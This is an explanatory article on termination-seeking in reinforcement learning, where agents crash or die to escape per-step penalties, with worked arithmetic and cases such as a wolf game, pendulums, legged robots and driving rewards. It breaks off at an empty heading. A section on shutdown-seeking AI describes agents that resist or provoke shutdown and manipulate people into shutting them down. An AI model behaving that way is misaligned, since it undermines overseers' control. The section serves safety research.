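# Termination-seeking agents when per-step rewards are negative

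## What does an agent gain or lose when an episode ends?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Suppose the designer gives the program a small negative reward for every step, and some disaster would end the task. The disaster would also stop the penalties, so the program may get its highest total reward by heading straight for it. Choosing an action because it ends the run and so prevents further penalties is called termination-seeking. It can happen even when the learning algorithm has no bugs and the program has found the best possible behaviour under the designer's rewards.

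The agent is the program that learns. At each step it observes the current state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until it ends, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return.

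A hypothetical delivery robot needs 100 steps to reach its goal. It loses c = 1 point per step and gets nothing for arriving, so a completed delivery has a return of −100. The robot can also crash at once and take a one-off catastrophe penalty of P points. Crashing gives a higher return than completing the delivery if P is less than 100.

The return often gives less weight to later rewards. A reward's weight is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. Discounting shrinks penalties in the same way, so the robot's 100 penalties of 1 point add up to −(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about −63.4.

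The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Without discounting, if each step gives a reward of −1, a robot 40 steps from its goal is in a state worth −40. The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discount factor γ times the value of the next state. This recursion has to stop somewhere, and where it stops strongly affects the values of earlier states.

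### Why charge for steps at all?

Designers penalize each step mostly to make agents finish quickly. If a delivery robot earned 1 point for arriving, with no discounting and no penalties, a delivery in 100 steps would score the same as one in 10,000. A per-step penalty makes the faster delivery score higher. It also discourages wandering, and a penalty proportional to motor effort saves energy. Discounting the reward for arrival would also favour speed, but the discount factor would then become part of the task.

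In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue for the simplest version, the minimum-time task, in which the agent receives −1 on every step until it reaches the goal. They tested it on a simulated two-link arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target, and compared it with two other reward schemes. One scored the arm at every step by its distance from the target, with a bonus for being inside it. The other gave 1 point for each step inside the target and 0 otherwise. Over 30 training runs per scheme, the distance-based reward gave the fastest learning, but the finished policies trained on −1 per step reached the target faster, by a factor of about three on the easy version of the task and two on the hard one. On four real robots, the −1 reward was enough to train policies from scratch, using camera images, in two to three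 hours.

A per-step penalty is a sensible choice with decent evidence behind it. But in the arm task, only success ends the episode, so ending quickly means succeeding quickly. The delivery robot's episode can end in two ways, and a penalty of 1 point per step does not distinguish between them.

### The zero at the end

A terminal state ends the episode, after which the agent neither collects nor loses any reward. *Reinforcement Learning* follows the usual convention of treating it as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of 0 at every step. Its value is therefore 0. The convention lets one formula for the return cover both tasks that end and tasks that do not. In a delivery task with a reward of −1 per step, the return from the last step is −1 + 0, or −1.

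Ending an episode is equivalent to giving the agent zero reward at every later step, which is an implicit choice of reward. This endless run of zeros is the best future available if every other reward is negative, and the worst if every other reward is positive.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses death for AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a fully general learning agent that no computer could run. AIXI's model of the world may assign probabilities to its possible next observations that add up to less than 1. The paper interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting. It proves that a reward-maximising agent with such a model behaves exactly as if death led to an absorbing state with reward 0, even though the model specifies no reward for death.

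Two theorems follow for a variant of the agent that knows its environment from the start. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some alternative has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to make death the best outcome instead of the worst.

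Martin and colleagues reasonably warn that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI. In their setting, death also carries no penalty, whereas the robot's crash carries a penalty of P. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on AIXI. It requires only that the reward after termination stay fixed at zero while the designer chooses the other rewards.

The value of a terminal state need not be zero. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a parameter to tune. In one case they consider, a deterministic task with the same reward r at every step, the best policy depends on whether the terminal value is above or below r/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving r forever. For the robot, with γ = 0.99, this threshold is −1/0.01 = −100. Shorter episodes are better when the terminal value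 is above −100, and longer ones are better when it is below. If the terminal value is −150, for example, a delivery is worth about −118 and driving forever is worth −100, so the robot should never arrive. A catastrophe penalty has a narrower effect, because it lowers the value of only one of the two ways the episode can end.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. It raises the value of every state under every policy by the same amount, b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, adding 2 points per step raises every value by 200.

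Whether the same holds for tasks with episodes is a textbook exercise, and the answer is no. Without discounting, the constant now adds b times the number of steps left, and different policies take different numbers of steps. Suppose the robot can choose between its direct route of 100 steps and a detour of 150:

- At −1 per step, the direct route returns −100 and the detour −150, so the direct route is better.
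- With 2 added to every reward, the direct route returns +100 and the detour +150, so the detour is better.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates the effect in an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. The test has two versions that differ only in the sign of the reward. When every reward is +1, the best policy is to keep moving between the first two states for as long as possible, and when every reward is −1, the best policy is to end the episode immediately.

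Designers sometimes shift every reward by a constant for reasons unrelated to when episodes end. For example, reward centering subtracts the average reward from each reward, which tends to reduce the experience needed for learning. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) points out that in a task with episodes, subtracting a large enough constant makes it optimal to finish as fast as possible, while adding a large enough one makes it optimal to avoid finishing.

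Their repair uses an older result on reward shaping. Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward leaves the best policies unchanged for any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and is 0 at terminal states. The repair sets Φ to b/(1 − γ) at every nonterminal state. The added term is then −b on an ordinary step, which is a constant shift. On a step into a terminal state it is −b/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of an endless series of those shifts. In effect, the absorbing state receives the same shift as every other state.

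With γ = 0.99 and the original penalty of 1 point per step, the direct route is worth −63.4 and the detour −77.9. Adding 2 to every reward changes these values to +63.4 and +77.9, which wrongly ranks the detour higher. If 200 is added instead of 2 on the final step, as the formula requires, both original values rise by 200, to 136.6 and 122.1, and the direct route is ahead again. The formula fails at γ = 1, where it would divide by zero, so De Asis and colleagues also give a version for undiscounted episodes that leaves ordinary steps unchanged and applies a single fixed adjustment at the end.

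Sometimes no designer chose the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) deals with scores that an algorithm infers from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. Adding a constant to the inferred scores fits the preference data equally well, so the data don't determine the constant. When episodes vary in length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy is to include the absorbing state, where the reward is always zero, in the training data to give the algorithm a fixed reference point.

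### Termination and truncation

In all these cases the episode ends because of something that happens in the task. In practice, many episodes end by truncation, which means they are cut off from outside, usually at a time limit. The difference matters because most algorithms learn by bootstrapping. Instead of waiting for the full return, they update their estimate of a state's value towards a target, the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. If the next state is terminal, the target is the reward alone, because nothing follows. If a time limit interrupted the task, more rewards would have followed, so the target should still include the discounted estimate for the last state reached.

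Suppose a time limit stops the robot just as it moves from 41 steps away from the goal to 40. Without discounting, the correct target for the state it just left is −1 − 40 = −41. An algorithm that incorrectly treats the interruption as a terminal state uses −1 instead, as if the robot had been one step from the goal. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the agent also passes through the same states with time to spare, so the estimate settles at a rough average of the correct and incorrect targets.

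The mistake was common. Gym, the library of practice environments that later became Gymnasium, used to report a single "done" signal for both termination and truncation. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* found that only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a popular learning algorithm, handled the distinction correctly in July 2022. Since version 0.26, the library has reported the two separately. Its maintainers rejected designs that would have let old code run unchanged because they thought users of that code would never have noticed the error.

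*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks this distinction as the most consequential implementation detail in the field. That is a strong claim, but experiments by Pardo and colleagues point the same way. One used a grid maze with a penalty of 1 point per step and a limit of 200 steps. Earlier researchers had found that reusing a large store of past experience badly slowed learning in this maze. Once the algorithm bootstrapped at the time limit, it learned much faster and the size of the store hardly mattered. In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

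Some time limits are part of the task, as in a match of fixed length. Reaching such a limit is termination, so the value of zero is correct, and the agent needs to observe how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues built a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move lost 1 point, standing still lost none, and an episode lasted three steps. An agent that could see the time left stood still whenever both goals were too far to reach, while an agent that could not see it moved anyway and lost points. The hopping robot, when it could see the time left in a fixed episode, learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall. The dive gained distance, and the fall did not reduce the robot's reward because the episode ended there.

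The designer chooses whether to label a failure as termination or truncation. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the Gymnasium documentation, lists a robot falling down as termination and a robot going out of bounds as truncation. The agent's estimate leaves out the remaining negative rewards after a termination but includes them after a truncation.

Time limits need the same care, since an agent may avoid the catastrophe penalty by letting time run out. In the minimum-time tasks of Vasan and colleagues, a timeout moves the arm to a new starting position, but the goal stays where it was and the episode continues. In their example, an agent has a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20 for each reset. If it times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps, its return is −385, made up of −120 for each timeout and −25 for the final steps.

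## When does crashing now score better than carrying on?

An agent that maximises its return crashes whenever the penalty for crashing is smaller than the net cost of finishing the task. Suppose the delivery robot is n steps from its goal, loses c points on each step and collects a reward of G points on arrival. Without discounting, carrying on returns G − nc and crashing at once returns −P. Crashing is better when −P is greater than G − nc, which rearranges to

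P < nc − G.

The right-hand side is the sum of the remaining step penalties minus any reward still to come. The robot has n = 100, c = 1 and G = 0, so its break-even crash penalty is 100. At P = 99 the best policy is to crash immediately, because the crash penalty, though 99 times the penalty for a single step, is less than the 100 points lost over all the remaining steps. At P = 101 the best policy is to make the delivery.

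Points the robot has already lost don't enter the inequality, because neither choice recovers them. The break-even penalty therefore changes as the robot moves. With P = 60, a robot 100 steps from its goal should crash, while one that starts 50 steps away should deliver. Normally each step brings the robot closer to the goal, so a robot that should deliver at the outset should still deliver later, but a setback can change this. Suppose P = 120, and the robot has lost 60 points and is 40 steps from the goal when it finds the corridor blocked. The only detour takes 130 steps. Crashing brings the total to −180 and finishing brings it to −190, so the robot should now crash, even though delivering was the better choice when it set out.

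When the results of actions are uncertain, the same comparison applies to expected penalties and rewards. It identifies the best policy, but an agent that has learned imperfectly may not follow that policy.

### Discounting and the reward for arriving

An immediate crash incurs the full penalty, whereas most of the step costs lie in the future and shrink under discounting. If the first step counts in full and the goal reward arrives with the last step, the condition for crashing becomes

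P < c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) − γⁿ⁻¹G.

For the robot, with 100 steps to go at 1 point each, the break-even penalties are:

| Goal reward | No discounting | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 63.4 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 44.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 26.4 | 10.0 |

At γ = 0.9, losing 1 point per step forever comes to a discounted total of only 10 points, so the break-even crash penalty is almost the same for a robot 1,000 steps from its goal as for one 100 steps away.

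Without discounting, each point of goal reward lowers the break-even penalty by one point. Once the goal reward exceeds 100, the robot should deliver even if crashing carries no penalty. With discounting, the goal reward shrinks more than almost all the per-step rewards because it comes last. At γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 100 is worth only about 37 at the start, so the crash penalty must exceed 26 to deter the robot from crashing. Discounting therefore raises the break-even penalty from 0 to 26, whereas it lowers the penalty when there is no goal reward. At γ = 0.9, the goal reward would have to be about 339,000 points before delivering scored better than crashing with no penalty.

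If crashing scores better than delivering, the robot should crash immediately, even though discounting shrinks a penalty that it puts off. Postponing the crash by one step loses 1 point but reduces the penalty by (1 − γ)P. At γ = 0.99, that reduction is more than 1 point only if P exceeds 100, and crashing beats delivering only when P is below 63.4.

### Russell and Norvig's grid

*Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives a classic example of the same trade-off when an agent can also fail by accident. The table below uses the boundaries from the third edition; the numbers differ between editions.

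The grid has four columns and three rows, with a wall in the second square of the middle row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. An exit worth +1 is in the top right corner, and an exit worth −1 is directly below it. Two five-step routes lead from the start to the +1 exit. One goes up the left side and along the top, and the other goes along the bottom and up the third column, beside the −1 exit. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A move into a wall leaves the agent in place. There is no discounting, and the agent receives the same negative reward for every step before it reaches an exit. If that reward is −0.04, for example, reaching the +1 exit in 10 steps gives a total return of 0.6.

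| Cost per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| More than 1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to +1, accepting some risk of slipping into −1 |
| 0.04 (the standard case) | Go the long way round to +1 instead of taking the shortcut past −1 |
| 0 to 0.0221 | Take no risk of slipping into −1, however many extra steps that needs |
| Below 0 (each step earns a reward) | Stay away from both exits for ever |

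The table has gaps because six other policies are best in other ranges of cost.

When the per-step penalty is smallest, the agent is so cautious that, in the square beside the −1 exit, it pushes against the wall on the opposite side. Eight times in ten it stays where it is, and otherwise it slips up or down, so this move can't take it into the −1 exit. Getting away takes five attempts on average, which loses 0.1 points at a penalty of 0.02 per step. Moving straight up would be quicker, but each attempt would have a 1 in 10 chance of ending at −1.

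When the per-step penalty c is highest, the agent in that same square deliberately walks into the −1 exit. The robot's inequality explains why, if we include the step needed to reach the failure. Without slips, the −1 exit is one step away and gives a return of −c − 1, while the +1 exit is two steps away and gives −2c + 1. The −1 exit is therefore better when c is greater than 2.

Slips lower this threshold. Solving the grid's equations for the same square gives these averages:

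- Heading for +1 takes 2.33 steps and ends with an exit reward of 0.75, because the agent sometimes slips into −1.
- Heading for −1 takes 1.38 steps and ends with an exit reward of −0.82, because the agent sometimes slips away and ends up at +1.

Choosing the −1 exit takes 0.95 fewer steps but gives up 1.57 points, so it is better when the penalty per step is more than about 1.65. This is slightly above the third edition's boundary of 1.6284. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) show the agent in this square turning towards +1 throughout the harshest band, which is correct only for penalties up to about 1.65.

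From other squares, the agent starts to choose failure at much lower per-step penalties. In the bottom right corner, the −1 exit is one step away and the +1 exit is four. Without slips, the −1 exit is better when the penalty for the three extra steps, 3c, is greater than the difference of 2 between the exit rewards, which means c is above 0.67. With slips, the threshold is about 0.45. So with slips and a penalty of 0.5 per step, an agent in the corner should take the −1 exit, while an agent just to the left of that exit should still head for +1, and a designer who tested only the second square would miss the problem.

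The book's later edition also changed how it counts rewards. Hahsler's *MDP*, which works through the grid in the programming language R, uses the newer convention, in which the move into an exit earns +1 or −1 with no step penalty. Every run therefore has one fewer penalty. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the value of the starting square rises from 0.705 to 0.745. The best policy stays the same, because a constant added once per episode doesn't affect the choice between exits.

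### Death without a penalty

Unlike the −1 exit, the ending that Martin and colleagues consider in their analysis of AIXI carries no penalty. In the robot's terms, P = 0, so the agent should end the episode whenever the remaining step penalties exceed the reward still to come.

The chance of death can be defined as the amount by which a model's total probability for the next percept (an observation together with a reward) falls short of 1, so the model doesn't need to represent death as an event. If the model gives one possible percept a probability of 0.6, another 0.3, and all others zero, the missing 0.1 is the chance that no percept arrives. The agent needs a new percept before it can choose its next action, so if none arrives, it never acts again.

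The proof that this kind of death is equivalent to an absorbing state with a reward of 0 (Theorem 5) uses a second environment with one extra percept, the death percept, which has a reward of 0. This percept receives all the missing probability, so the probabilities add up to 1, and once it appears, it repeats forever. Every history in which the agent survives keeps the same probability and rewards, and the histories in which it dies add only zeros from the moment of death. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the best policy is also the same.

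Both theorems about an agent that knows its environment rely on the fact that a certainly fatal action has a value of exactly 0. After such an action, every possible percept has probability zero, so every term in the expected return is zero.

- **Theorem 7** covers rewards that are never negative. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one action has a value other than 0, since otherwise there is nothing to decide. With no negative rewards, that value must be positive. The agent therefore has something better than the fatal action and does not take it.
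- **Theorem 8** covers rewards that are always negative. Any action that leaves some chance of survival then has a negative value, because the agent may receive at least one more reward. A fatal action is worth 0, which is higher, so the agent takes one if it can.

These proofs are short because they leave out the difficult part of the robot's problem, which is comparing the penalty for dying with the penalties for continuing. With no penalty for dying and no positive rewards ahead, the sign of the rewards is enough to show whether dying scores better.

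Subtracting 1 from every reward, which moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], can make dying score better than living. For example, if an agent with γ = 0.9 would receive 0.7 on every step for as long as it lived, living is worth 7 and dying is worth 0. After the shift, it receives −0.3 on every step, so living is worth −3 and dying is still worth 0.

Shifting the reward after death by the same amount as the other rewards prevents the reversal. Death then gives −1 on every step and is worth −10, so living is again worth 7 more than dying. An immediate one-off penalty of 10 for dying would have the same effect.

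An agent would be indifferent to ending the episode only if crashing and carrying on had exactly the same value. For the undiscounted robot, that requires a penalty of exactly 100. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) finds a related difficulty with agents that have a shutdown button. Three theorems suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try either to prevent the button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

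AIXI has to learn about its environment, but no agent can observe its own death, so each risky step it survives counts as evidence that its surroundings are safe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, along the path it actually takes, tends to zero even when the true risk does not. It can still believe that an untried action is fatal. In their example, an agent that always stays away from a cliff never gets evidence against its belief that jumping would kill it. By the same reasoning, a termination-seeking agent that tried a risky way to die and survived would become less confident that this method would kill it.

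### Termination-seeking as a safety measure

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use the reversal as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an AI system down if it crosses some line, such as acquiring a dangerous ability. Designers normally have to specify the line, and a sufficiently intelligent agent may find a way around it. An agent whose rewards are all negative would need no explicit line, because once it became competent enough to destroy itself, it would have an incentive to do so instead of improving itself towards superintelligence.

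They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to self-destruct is a significant design challenge. This is a serious weakness, because negative rewards give the agent a reason to stop but not to stop harmlessly. For the delivery robot, an off switch and a crash both end the negative rewards, and it will choose the crash if that is quicker and the penalty is small enough.

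*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea into a proposal to build AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, with obstacles in the way so that they do useful work first. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe that opens with cryptographic codes, and people offer the system access in exchange for completed tasks. If the system learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill against people. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing, and that a system that has shut down can't keep gathering resources to make sure it succeeded. They would reward shutdown directly in training, and they cite the result of Martin and colleagues as a possible remedy if a system came to value pressing the button for its own sake.

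The main objection, raised by Soares and colleagues in 2015, is that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down. It might, for example, behave so badly that they felt they had to. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a problem of designing the obstacles well, and that a system which only wants to shut down lets designers fail safely and try again. They suggest responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the system running with too little computing power to do anything else, so that it would be shut down sooner if it cooperated. They concede that this may not work for superintelligent systems. Their reply also depends on the first failure being mild, and they note in passing that a system with access to a bomb might kill many people when it destroys itself.

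## Have agents learned to die or crash to stop paying costs?

In 2021 a wolf in a simple computer game became famous on the Chinese internet for running into rocks. Its designers had used reinforcement learning to train it to catch sheep. A catch earned 10 points, hitting a rock lost 1 point and ended the wolf's life, and each second without a catch lost 0.1 points. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the designers found after 20,000 training iterations that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. They had learned to hit a rock because that lost fewer points than chasing sheep and failing.

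Suppose an attempt lasts 20 seconds. A failed chase then loses 2 points, while hitting a rock at once loses 1. If the wolf catches a sheep with probability p, and every chase takes the full 20 seconds, chasing has an expected return of 10p − 2, so hitting the rock is better whenever p is below 10%. If catches come halfway through the attempt on average, the threshold falls to about 9%.

If an attempt lasts 10 seconds, even a hopeless chase loses only 1 point, so hitting the rock is never better. If it lasts 60 seconds, the wolf needs a 50% chance of a catch before chasing is worthwhile.

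### The effect of present skill

A wolf that reliably catches a sheep within 20 seconds gets at least 8 points, so the best policy never crashes into a rock. A designer who compared crashing with the best possible play would have found nothing wrong with the wolf's rewards.

But a learning agent has to estimate returns from its own experience, and early in training most of that experience is of playing badly. Whether it learns to crash therefore depends on how the return from crashing compares with what it can earn at its current skill, rather than with what the best possible play would earn.

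The same applies to the delivery robot. With a crash penalty of 150, a robot that drives straight to its goal loses 100 points and has no reason to crash. An untrained robot that moves back and forth at random along a straight corridor, with a wall behind its starting point, needs about 10,000 steps on average to reach a goal 100 steps away. Crashing is far better for that robot than carrying on, and remains better until it learns to arrive in fewer than 150 steps on average.

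Crashing early also makes it harder for the wolf to learn to chase, because it gets little practice if it heads for the nearest rock. Most learning algorithms keep trying some other actions at random, so the wolf can still improve, but it may take a long time.

One of the designers, known as Sdust, said in an online video that the main problem was too little training. The wolf did learn to catch sheep after more iterations, which makes sense because chasing becomes the better choice once it succeeds often enough. Others reasonably blamed the rewards. If the time penalty had been 0.01 points per second, a failed 20-second chase would have lost only 0.2 points, and even a wolf that never caught anything would have done better to keep trying.

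The wolf example is a good illustration, but it is weak evidence because a designer gave the explanation without reporting catch rates or a second training run under different rewards.

### A pendulum that pushes itself over

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) give a more careful demonstration in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, using a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that has to balance upright on a pivot. At each step the controller applies a turning force (torque) of τ = θα, where α is the rod's angle from upright and θ is the policy's only parameter. A negative θ pushes the rod back towards upright, and a positive θ pushes it further in the direction it is leaning. The penalty at each step is α² + τ², which counts both leaning and effort.

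Because θ was the only number to choose, Hämäläinen and colleagues could plot the average cost of an episode over a range of θ. A learner that lowers its cost by making small changes to θ moves downhill on this curve and stops at the bottom of whichever valley it is in.

When episodes ran for a fixed time, the curve had two minima. At the lower one, at about θ = −0.1, the controller kept the rod up. At the other, near θ = 0, the controller saved effort by doing nothing, and the rod hung straight down. Simulated humanoids similarly lie on the ground if the penalty for effort is too large.

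Next, the researchers ended the episode whenever the rod tipped more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees) from upright. Ending episodes early is common and usually speeds up learning. It removed the false valley near zero, because the rod could no longer hang down and stay there. But it created a new one at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the rod over, which ends the episode and stops the costs.

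The position of this valley follows from the equations of the simulation. For small angles, the rod accelerates away from upright at a rate of (θ + 0.098)α, where 0.098 is the contribution of gravity. Pushing harder shortens the fall but adds effort at every step. If the rod starts at rest, the total cost of a fall is roughly proportional to

(1 + θ²)/√(θ + 0.098).

This is lowest at θ ≈ 0.52, close to the valley in the plot. It falls from 3.2 at θ = 0 to 1.6 at θ = 0.5, so a controller that starts by doing nothing can halve its cost by knocking the rod over. Moving θ slightly in the other direction, towards the policy that balances, at first slows the fall and increases the cost. A learner that starts at θ = 0 and makes only small improvements would therefore move away from the balancing policy.

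Positive rewards reverse the effect, because a fall then forfeits all the remaining rewards. Hämäläinen and colleagues replaced the costs with a reward of e^(−α²) + e^(−τ²) per step, which is always above 0 and reaches 2 when the rod is upright and the controller applies no torque. With the same rule for ending episodes, the false valley disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the costs and added an alive bonus, a constant reward for every step on which the episode has not ended. However, the exponential rewards slowed the search in a separate test where an optimiser chose the torque for each step directly.

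The false valley was measured by running the simulation across values of θ. It shows that a learner could get stuck pushing the rod over, but not how often this happens. Trained agents have been measured in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers the rewards from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that negative rewards led to shorter episodes and fewer successes than neutral rewards on a task with several possible endings.

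### Legged robots

Robots that learn to walk in simulation face the same combination of penalties and early endings. Designers typically penalise effort and jerky movement at every step, and they end the episode when the robot falls. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching movements to simulated characters, ends episodes at a fall partly because the data from early training would otherwise consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground. A character that falls gets zero reward for the rest of the episode, which deters falling unless the rewards it misses are negative.

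The widely used training code legged_gym has a simple defence. It grew out of *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trained thousands of simulated robots at once. The documentation for *legged_robot_config.py* in a later version, LeggedGym-Ex, lists a setting that allows only positive rewards and is on by default. At each step, LeggedGym-Ex adds up the weighted reward terms and replaces the total with zero if it is negative.

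The main positive term usually measures how closely the robot follows a commanded speed. It equals e^(−error²/0.25) before weighting, so a robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second scores only 0.018, which penalties can easily outweigh.

Suppose the rewards and penalties for a robot early in training total −0.48 per step. An episode lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, and the default discount factor is 0.99. Staying up for the whole episode is worth −48, while falling after 10 steps is worth −4.6. The default termination penalty is zero, so falling gives the higher return. If each step's total is clipped at zero, both outcomes are worth 0, and a single step with a positive total would make staying up better.

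The drawback of this protection is that the robot can no longer distinguish a bad step from a worse one. The default shows only that the code prevents the robot from gaining by falling. Published measurements of a legged robot that learned to fall to escape penalties are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026, though designers do describe related faults.

One of them is procrastination. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot received its reward for reaching a target only at the end of the episode, but it incurred penalties throughout, and these were larger when it walked. It learned to stand and wait until the last moment, then run to the target, because discounting makes later penalties count less. With γ = 0.99 and no penalty for waiting, the delivery robot's 100 penalties of 1 point would be worth −63.4 if it set off at once and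 −23.2 if it waited 100 steps first. The legged robot postponed its penalties, whereas a termination-seeking agent avoids its remaining penalties by ending the episode.

The opposite fault is refusing to take risks. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes legged robots that stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. They never cross if the only thing drawing them forward is a reward for following the commanded speed. The best choice here also depends on the robot's current skill. A beginner would fall on most attempts, so it earns more reward by stopping than by trying, even though an expert would do better by crossing.

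### Rewards for driving

Self-driving cars offer a broader set of examples, though the evidence comes from estimated returns rather than the behavior of trained agents. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examines 10 in detail. For the 9 with enough information, it compares the estimated return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Most people would choose the parked car, but the crash has the higher return under 7 of the 9 reward functions.

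In most of these seven cases, the car earns so much reward during the first half of the drive that the crash hardly matters, so the results don't show that all seven cars would crash to escape penalties. To separate the two causes, the last column of this table covers a car that crashes at once, before it has earned anything. It uses the collision penalties and assumptions of Knox and colleagues and leaves out any penalty for the moment before impact.

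| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Crash at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | −11 |
| Town, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | −50 |
| Original CARLA simulator test | 501 | 0 | −2 |
| Town, with training begun from human examples | 16,900 | 0 | −1,100 |
| Motorway | 674 | 0 | −10 |
| Town, along a prescribed path | 599 | 25 | −1 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 0 |

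An immediate crash beats staying parked only in the first two rows, where the penalties for standing still add up to more than the penalty for a collision. In the other five, a drive that ends in a crash beats staying parked because the car is rewarded for making progress. The CARLA test, for example, gives 1 point per metre, so a car collects 500 points on the way to a crash that loses it about 2. A car trained on those rewards may drive recklessly, but it gains nothing from ending the episode, since it would earn about twice as much by arriving.

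The roundabout task is the most similar to the delivery robot's. The car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second, and an episode lasts up to 50 seconds, so staying parked loses 50 points. Crashing loses 11 points, 10 for the collision and 1 for leaving the lane. These figures leave out discounting, as Knox and colleagues do throughout, but the car's learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, with a decision every 0.4 seconds. With discounting, staying parked loses about 29 points, which is still more than the loss from crashing.

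In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) later apply the reasoning to a car blocked by an obstacle. A human driver would wait, but the car might hit the obstacle because the penalties for a long wait can exceed the penalty for a collision. In the roundabout task, the waiting penalties exceed the collision penalty after 11 seconds if the road never clears. But driving at the ideal speed earns a net 49 points per second, so one second of driving at the end would make up for almost any wait. The car should crash only if it expects the obstacle to stay until the episode is nearly over.

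#### How many crashes are acceptable?

In the other two of the nine reward functions, staying parked has a higher return than a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became better than driving. In one of the two, the car has to cross an intersection. The return is 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the car succeeds 83.5% of the time, or about five times for each crash. The crossing is 20 metres long, so that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

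The other is LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its break-even point, where driving scores the same as staying parked, is about 25 successful 40-metre drives per crash, or one crash every 1.02 kilometres. (Knox and colleagues print a return of −515.71 for a crash, but their reward formula and break-even point both give about −2,342.) This is the stricter of the two reward functions, but driving can still score better than staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

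The distances look especially bad because the tasks are so short, and the number of successes per crash is easier to interpret. Five successes per crash is still a very low standard, and step penalties lower it further. The intersection task has a 20-second limit when the view is clear and a 60-second limit when something blocks it. If nothing else changed, the longer limit would reduce the return from staying parked to −3, and driving would be better than parking even with fewer than two successes per crash.

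Knox and colleagues derived these results from the reward functions, without training any agents. They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research they reviewed. They suggest that designers may have caught such problems before publication by watching their agents and adjusting the rewards. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. If designers did catch these problems early, published papers will tend to understate how often agents learn to crash, and the wolf may be unusual mainly because its designers discussed it publicly.

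#### Beginners and collision penalties

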